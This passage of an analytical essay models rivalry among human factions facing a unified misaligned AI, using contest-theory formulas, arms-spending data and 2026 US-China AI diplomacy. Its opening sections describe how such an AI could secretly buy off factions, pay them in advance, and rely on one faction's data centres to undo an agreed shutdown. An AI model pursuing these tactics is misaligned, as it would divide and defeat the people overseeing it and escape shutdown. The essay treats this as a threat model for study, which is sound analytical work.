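In Niou and Zeigler's model, the enemy cannot recruit one of the allies, and in Münster's model the groups are fixed. But a misaligned AI could offer technology, money or help against rivals to a government or a company in return for its support or neutrality. These offers could be secret and different for each faction.

Suppose five equally strong factions face an AI as strong as all of them together. Each side's strength is fixed, and if the factions win, those that fought divide the prize equally. The table shows the least the AI would have to offer the next faction to get it to switch sides, which is what that faction could expect from staying loyal.

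| Factions already on the AI's side | Price of the next, decisiveness 1 | Price of the next, decisiveness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of the prize | 10% of the prize |
| 1 | 10% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 2.9% |

When decisiveness is 1, the AI gains exactly as much from a defection as it must give the defector, so it has no reason to make an offer. When decisiveness is 2, recruiting the first faction raises the chance that the AI's side wins from 50 to 69 per cent. The AI could promise this faction 15 per cent of the prize if their side wins, and both would be better off. Each defection also reduces what the AI must offer the next faction, because the remaining factions expect to win less.

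Something like this happened in Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed there in 1519 with several hundred Spaniards and captured the Aztec capital two years later with the help of tens of thousands of indigenous allies. The most important came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The Spanish crown later gave Tlaxcala privileges that other towns did not get, but Tlaxcala too came under colonial rule.

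A faction has to ask why the AI would keep its promise after winning. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) finds that a misaligned AI stronger than humans cooperates with them when they can credibly punish it for misbehaviour. A faction that helped to defeat all the others might no longer be able to punish it. The AI could get around this by giving the faction its reward in advance, for example a new weapon. A faction might also accept a doubtful promise if it expected its partners to accept one first.

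An AI also depends on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, but it may need only those who can supply them. One faction that keeps its data centres running could undo a shutdown that all the others had agreed on.

The possibility of separate deals makes an alliance more likely to break up, which raises rivalry spending in the dual-use model. A partner who leaves may also take its arms to the enemy, so each ally has more to fear than the three-way fight in that model. Factions could respond by offering one another better terms to stay, but only if they knew which of them the AI had approached.

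### Would every faction lose everything?

An alliance that loses in Niou and Zeigler's model gets nothing. Many people who worry about AI expect the same if humanity loses, because a misaligned AI with no use for humans might leave them nothing to live on. If so, all factions have a strong common interest in winning. Fighting a partner would also be more dangerous, since it could let the AI win. Both are reasons for factions to reduce rivalry spending.

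*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes less complete defeats of humanity. If several AI systems compete and people can move between their territories, each system has to limit how much it takes, or its victims will leave. Humans can also threaten to produce only enough to survive, which makes stealing from them unprofitable. This idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa.

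If defeat by the AI would be only partial, factions would keep more after losing, so they would gain less by fighting it. In Münster's model, this means a smaller share of resources is at stake between the two sides, which weakens the group cohesion effect and raises spending on rivalry between factions. The losses may also be very unequal. A faction that controls something the AI needs might expect to do fairly well under its rule. It would then contribute little to the common defence while keeping its arms against the other factions, and would be an obvious candidate for a separate deal with the AI.

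### Do governments see a common enemy?

All of these models assume that the parties know who their enemy is. The US and Chinese governments spent 2026 talking about the dangers of AI, but mostly treated each other as the main competitor.

At a summit in Beijing in May, the US and China agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing US technology on an industrial scale, and that Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI tool. Bessent said at the time that the two countries wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Those actors are a common enemy of a kind, but they are human, not a unified AI.

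A second summit followed in Washington in September. The White House announced that the new dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

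In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country could be one trigger for a notice. Before sending notices, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model of two countries disputing a resource, equal rivals likewise arm more heavily in total than unequal ones.

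Before a third summit in Shenzhen, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent's aims for the dialogue included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the meeting on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

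VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By the reasoning about armed peace, partners keep most of their precautionary arms when nobody can check whether a promise is being kept. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

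Other countries have joined groups led by the two powers. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, had 26 signatories by November, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

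Neither bloc acts as one. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and days after signing the November declaration, Australia and Singapore kept their own AI talks with Beijing open. Companies also make many of the important decisions. Fewer factions would mean less rivalry pressure, so treating humanity as only two factions would probably understate the rivalry.

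Even people within one country disagree about whether there is an enemy. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A few days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, and a member of Congress called for banning it.

If a government sees a one-in-ten chance of a contest with a misaligned AI, Münster's formulas apply as if the insecure share between the sides were a tenth as large. This removes most of the group cohesion effect that a certain contest would produce, so rivalry spending stays close to what it would be without an enemy.

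Warnings through the incident channel could bring governments' beliefs closer together, since each would learn about failures it could not observe itself. Rivalry makes such warnings valuable, but it also gives governments a reason to withhold them, because a government that reports an escaped AI reveals how advanced its systems are and how poorly it controls them.

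## How much of humanity's resources would internal rivalry absorb?

No published estimate of this share appears to exist. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* treats humanity as a single player. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a cost of conflict for humans, defined as the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that they lose if bargaining with the AI fails. This cost does not include losses from conflict among humans.

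The estimates below are therefore original and untested. They extend Münster's model of separate weapons to a contest between m equally strong human factions and one unified AI. If humans and the AI have equal resources, rivalry absorbs about 3 to 5 per cent of human resources when the factions arm against each other as much as states do today. It absorbs 22 to 30 per cent when they arm almost as heavily as Germany and Japan did in 1939, and 59 to 67 per cent when they arm as the great powers did in 1943. Each range covers two cases, one in which both sides keep producing and one in which everyone puts everything into the fight.

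The result depends mainly on the rivalry pressure, k = aγ(m − 1). With a = 1, two factions that can seize everything from each other have a k of 1, and five such factions have a k of 4. Six factions that dispute only 5 per cent of what they hold have a k of 0.25. The AI has no internal rivalry in these calculations, although a real one might.

### If both sides keep producing

The calculation starts from Münster's case of two unequal groups. Suppose ten people, each with one unit of resources, form a group of eight and a group of two, and a, b, γ, δ and h all equal 1. Each member of the larger group then puts 7/8 of a unit into rivalry, and each member of the pair puts in 1/2. The larger group has four times the resources, but each group sends only half a unit to the fight between them, so each gets half of what the ten people produce. Each member of the pair gets a quarter of the output,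 and each member of the larger group gets a sixteenth.

A unified AI is a group of one, so it has no internal rivals to arm against. Münster gives every individual the same resources, which would make the AI no stronger than a single faction. With aγ = 0.1, such an AI could match the external effort of three factions but not of four. To allow for a stronger AI, let each side have any amount of resources, and let R be the total.

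X is the factions' total rivalry spending, Y is their external effort, Z is the AI's external effort, and E is everything that both sides devote to production. All output goes into one pool. With b, δ and h at 1, one more small unit raises a party's payoff by these proportions:

external effort by a faction: Z/(Y(Y + Z))

external effort by the AI: Y/(Z(Y + Z))

rivalry by a faction: k/X

production by either side: 1/E

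Each party stops where all its uses are equally good. The two expressions for external effort must both equal 1/E, which is possible only if Y = Z = E/2. Setting k/X equal to 1/E gives X = kE. The four uses have to add up to R, so

E = R/(2 + k)

X = kR/(2 + k)

Rivalry absorbs k/(2 + k) of the combined resources of the humans and the AI, and all of it comes from the human factions. If each side has 100 units and k is 0.25, the factions together put about 22 units into rivalry, 44 into fighting the AI and 33 into production. The AI puts about 44 units into fighting and 56 into production.

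The humans and the AI still get half of the output each, even though only the humans waste resources on internal quarrels. Because both sides draw on the same output, one more unit of production raises what each side gets by the same proportion. If the AI fought harder than the humans, its next unit of fighting would raise its share by a smaller proportion than theirs would, so the AI would do better to produce more and the humans to fight more. The two sides balance only when they fight each other equally hard. The human factions keep up with the AI by producing less.

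As a result, the humans' rivalry lowers the AI's income as well as their own. Each side gets 44.4 units, down from the 50 it would get without the rivalry. The 22.2 units that the factions use against each other therefore reduce each side's income by 5.6 units. Each side also puts 5.6 fewer units into fighting the other, because there is a smaller pool to fight over. An AI with no use for anything humans make would not lose income in this way, so we can infer little from the equal division about how such an AI would fare.

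Free-riding does not affect these numbers. A faction that fights the AI shares the benefit with all the others, but it also has to share whatever it produces, so it has no reason to prefer either producing or fighting. If k were zero, the factions would behave exactly like a united humanity.

As with groups of equal size, sharing a pool with an opponent does not reduce rivalry below its level in isolation. With k = 0.25, the factions spend 22 per cent of their resources on rivalry here, compared with 20 per cent if there were no AI.

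A poorer humanity spends a larger fraction of its resources on internal rivalry. If humans hold 40 per cent of all resources and k is still 0.25, they put 28 per cent of their own resources into rivalry, 56 per cent into fighting the AI and 17 per cent into production. If they hold 75 per cent, they put 15 per cent into rivalry.

The equal division holds only while each side has enough resources to match the other's external effort. At k = 0.25, humans need at least a third of all resources to do this, and the AI needs at least 22 per cent. When the two sides have equal resources, the equal division holds up to k = 1, where the human factions put two thirds of their resources into rivalry and one third into fighting the AI, and produce nothing. Above k = 1, more rivalry means less effort against the AI, because the factions have no production left to cut. At k = 4, rivalry takes 86 per cent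 of human resources, and humans get 35 per cent of the output, all of which the AI produces.

### If everything goes into the fight

In a war for survival, there might be no separate output to divide. Suppose humans and the AI put everything they have into weapons, and the winner takes a prize of fixed value, such as control of the world's resources afterwards. The weapons for fighting the AI are separate from those for fighting human partners, so each faction has to choose between them.

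Let p be humanity's chance of winning, Y/(Y + Z), where Z is now everything the AI has. One more small unit against the AI raises a faction's expected payoff by the proportion (1 − p)/Y, and one more unit of rivalry raises it by k/X. Setting these equal gives

X/Y = k/(1 − p)

and the share of human resources that goes into rivalry is

X/(X + Y) = k/(k + 1 − p)

This still contains p, which depends on how much the factions send against the AI. If each side has one unit of resources, then X = 1 − Y and 1 − p = 1/(1 + Y), so Y solves

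kY² + (1 + k)Y = 1

A united humanity would have an even chance in this contest. The table shows what happens to a divided one.

| k | Rivalry | External effort | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 5% | 95% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 29% |
| 4 | 82% | 18% | 15% |

At low values of k, rivalry absorbs a larger share of humanity's resources when people stop producing than when they keep producing. At k = 0.026, the share is 5 per cent instead of 3. It is larger because the factions use some of the resources freed from production to guard against one another.

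The formula also implies that rivalry takes a larger share as victory becomes more likely. When p is high, another unit of resources used against the AI raises p only slightly, while another unit used against a partner is as useful as before. The next table keeps k at 0.25 and varies the share of the world's resources that humans hold.

| Humans' share of all resources | Rivalry, share of human resources | Humanity's chance | Chance if united |
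|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 16% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 41% | 50% |
| 80% | 45% | 69% | 80% |
| 90% | 56% | 80% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

The last column agrees with a theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which formalizes the symmetry argument behind strategy-stealing. A coalition with 99 per cent of the players divides itself into 99 parts, each as large as the minority, and each part independently follows the minority's policy. The proof assumes that the coalition has a single policy for all its members. Without a single policy, humans with 99 per cent of the resources still win 95 per cent of the time in the table, but they are more than five times as likely to lose as they would be if united.

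There is some evidence that internal rivalry grows when the common enemy is less threatening. In Bhattacharya and Rampal's experiment, subjects fought harder within their group when it had an advantage over its opponent. The worst clashes between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists came after Japan's advance had slowed. In neither case did the rivals have a fixed budget and nothing to produce, so this evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

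If humans would die out after a defeat, part of what the factions stand to gain from victory is their common survival, which they cannot fight over afterwards. This lowers the rivalry pressure in proportion. If survival accounts for three quarters of each faction's gain from victory and the disputed prize for one quarter, a k of 1 has the effect of a k of 0.25, and with equal resources the share of humanity's resources absorbed by rivalry falls from 59 to 30 per cent. The reduction is smaller for a faction that expects to live well under the AI.

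### How much do dual-use weapons help?

When every weapon works equally well against the AI and against partners, a fully mobilised faction does not have to choose between arming against one and arming against the other. All of its resources count against the AI however much it distrusts its partners, so humanity's chance of winning is the same as if it were united. In the earlier dual-use model, allies gave up some of their output to insure against each other, but here they have no output left to give up.

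Weapons that are only partly dual-use turn out to help much less than one might expect. Suppose a weapon bought for rivalry is worth a fraction u of a specialised weapon when it faces the AI, while the specialised weapon is useless against partners. A faction that buys one more rivalry weapon then gives up only 1 − u of external effort, so rivalry weapons are cheaper and the faction buys more of them. The condition for the best choice becomes

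k/X = (1 − u)(1 − p)/Y

where Y now includes what rivalry weapons contribute against the AI. The external effort lost to rivalry is (1 − u)X. If we call this L, the condition turns into k/L = (1 − p)/Y, which no longer contains u. The loss is the same as with completely separate weapons.

With equal resources and k = 0.25, for example, humanity loses 30 per cent of its possible external effort when the weapons are separate. If rivalry weapons are half as good against the AI as specialised ones (u = 0.5), the factions double the share of resources they put into rivalry weapons to 60 per cent, and the loss is again 30 per cent. The loss falls only once u passes 0.70, when the factions have no specialised weapons left to replace. At u = 0.9, all resources go into rivalry weapons, the loss is 10 per cent and humanity's chance is 47 per cent.

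This result assumes that the factions can keep buying more of the mixed weapons at the same price and that they use those weapons against the AI. While a faction holds a fully dual-use army in reserve, that army is in effect a separate weapon, because it isn't being used against the AI.

### What would k be?

We can infer k from how much people already spend on arming against each other. Without an outside enemy and with constant returns to scale, the one-group formula says that factions spend a share s = k/(1 + k) of their resources on arms. Turned around, this is

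k = s/(1 − s)

The conversion does not require knowing a, γ and m separately. It also accounts for any tendency to overspend like that found in the laboratory experiments, because s is what people actually spend.

According to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military budgets, the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. This was 2.5 per cent of world output, the highest share since 2009, and implies a k of about 0.026. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to lead rival factions in a contest with AI, also spent roughly 2.5 per cent of their combined output. The United States spent 3.1 per cent of its own output and China an estimated 1.7 per cent.

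The Second World War provides a high case. Economic historians estimate that in 1943 military spending took 70 per cent of national income in Germany, 61 per cent in the Soviet Union, 55 per cent in Britain, 43 per cent in Japan, 42 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in Italy. The average, weighted by the size of the six economies, is about 49 per cent, which implies a k of just under 1. A middle case is a share of 20 per cent, slightly below what Germany (23 per cent) and Japan (22 per cent) spent in 1939, as the war in Europe began.

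The next table converts these shares into rivalry spending for a humanity that has the same resources as the AI.

| Spending on arms (s) | Comparable to | k | Rivalry if both sides produce | Rivalry if everything goes into the fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | The world in 2025 | 0.026 | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | Just below Germany and Japan in 1939 | 0.25 | 22% | 30% |
| 50% | The six great powers in 1943 | 1 | 67% | 59% |
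| 80% | Above any great power in the war | 4 | 86% | 82% |

The last row is an extreme. Japan reached 76 per cent in 1944 and Germany probably came close, and both economies then collapsed. The 1943 row is also a harsh comparison for partners, because those countries were fighting a world war, not insuring themselves against allies. It fits a case where humans are at war with each other when they have to face the AI.

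### Why military spending is a poor guide

Military budgets include a good deal of spending unrelated to rivalry between major factions, and to that extent a k of 0.026 is too high. SIPRI counts soldiers' pensions, peacekeeping and military space programmes. Some governments arm mainly against rebels at home. Nigeria's spending rose by 55 per cent in 2025 as insurgencies worsened security, and Somalia's has grown because of its war with the Islamist group al-Shabab. Governments may also buy weapons to create jobs or for prestige.

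Some of the spending that the figures leave out is too small to change the world total by much. SIPRI excludes civil defence and has no usable data for a few countries, including North Korea. Iran also funds part of its missile and drone programme with oil revenue outside the official budget.

A more serious omission is rivalry outside the armed forces, such as export controls, duplicate chip industries and secrecy about safety research. If these cost the world as much as its armed forces do, s would be about 5 per cent. NATO's members set themselves the same target in 2025 for 2035, although up to 1.5 points can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. With s at 5 per cent, k is 0.053, and rivalry takes 9 per cent of resources under total mobilisation.

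World output may also be the wrong basis for comparing military spending, because people need much of that output to stay alive and governments can't divert that part to any war. Military spending was 6.9 per cent of government spending in 2025. If government budgets are a better measure of the resources factions can redirect, k is 0.074 and rivalry under total mobilisation takes 12 per cent. The estimate of k also depends on the assumption of constant returns. If doubling productive effort quadrupled output (h = 2), the same military spending would imply a k twice as high.

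Low spending on arms can also be a sign of fear, since arms bring little leverage when war would be very destructive. Suppose the prospect of nuclear war removes nine tenths of what force could otherwise win. If the factions stopped believing in that prospect, perhaps because one of them had found a way to disable the others' missiles, k would be ten times as high, or about 0.26. That would move today's world to the middle row of the table even if the factions distrusted each other no more than before. The AI could have the opposite effect by making war between the factions more destructive.

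The biggest problem is that k changes. The United States spent 1 per cent of its national income on the military in 1939 and 42 per cent in 1943, so a calculation based on its peacetime budget would have put k at 0.01 instead of 0.72. Ukraine spent 3.7 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2016. SIPRI estimates that it spent 40 per cent in 2025, which raises k from 0.04 to 0.67. Ukraine's own burden is smaller than this suggests, because its partners provided $52.2 billion for its state budget that year. If we add this money to its output, the share falls to about 32 per cent and k to 0.47, which is still twelve times its 2016 value.

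Both countries increased their spending because they were at war, not because of their allies. But their spending shows that a peacetime average is a poor guide to what happens after an agreement breaks down. Today's figure describes factions that mostly accept existing borders and property, so it does not show how they would divide something that does not exist yet, such as the technology and industry left over after a war with an AI.

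### Which parameter matters most?

With equal resources, total mobilisation and k = 0.25, internal rivalry takes 30 per cent of human resources. Doubling k raises this share to 44 per cent. Doubling the AI's resources instead lowers it from 30 to 26 per cent. The share falls to 17 per cent if the contest with the AI is more decisive (b = 2 instead of 1) and rises to 46 per cent if it is less decisive (b = 0.5).

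Decisiveness against the AI therefore affects how much the factions spend on rivalry about as much as k does. But it hardly affects humanity's chance of winning, which is between 41 and 42 per cent in all three cases. When b is high, the factions divert less, but each unit they divert reduces that chance more. Humanity's chance of winning depends much more on k, which also has by far the widest range of plausible values. The highest k in the table is more than 150 times the lowest.

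The most uncertain part of k is γ, the insecure share, which could be almost anything. Most economists set a at or near 1. The number of factions could be two, if the world divides into an American and a Chinese bloc, or ten or more, if companies and middle powers act for themselves. k is nine times as large with ten factions as with two. With two factions and a = 1, today's military spending implies that force could decide less than 3 per cent of what they hold. With ten factions, it implies less than 0.3 per cent. If the two factions had no agreement about what would follow a victory over the AI, γ would be 1 and k would rise about fortyfold.

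Economists could estimate k without knowing γ by studying how alliances divide joint gains. In Münster's formula, when a partner increases its arms by 1 per cent, its share of the gains rises by k/m per cent. With two partners and a k of 0.25, a 10 per cent increase in one partner's arms should therefore raise its share by about 1.2 per cent. This effect might appear in trade concessions, command posts, basing rights and contributions to common budgets, though it would be hard to separate from the effects of whatever led the partner to arm.

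It would also help to know whom a country is arming against, but most governments publish budgets by service or type of equipment, and some now publish less than they used to. SIPRI estimates that Russia classified about 79 per cent of its national defence budget in 2025, up from 73 per cent the year before. NATO does not publish the detailed data behind its totals, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. For AI, the most useful figures would be how much governments and companies spend on protecting their systems from each other, how much they spend on controlling the systems themselves, and how much would serve both purposes. The last figure matters because, by the calculation above, dual-use systems reduce the loss from rivalry only if they are nearly as good against an AI as systems built for that purpose.

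A laboratory experiment could test the formulas more directly. Each subject would divide a fixed budget among production, arming against a partner, and arming against a common opponent played by a computer. A rule would protect most of what the partners earned together. Experimenters could vary the protected share and the opponent's strength, and see whether rivalry between the partners rises as the opponent gets weaker.
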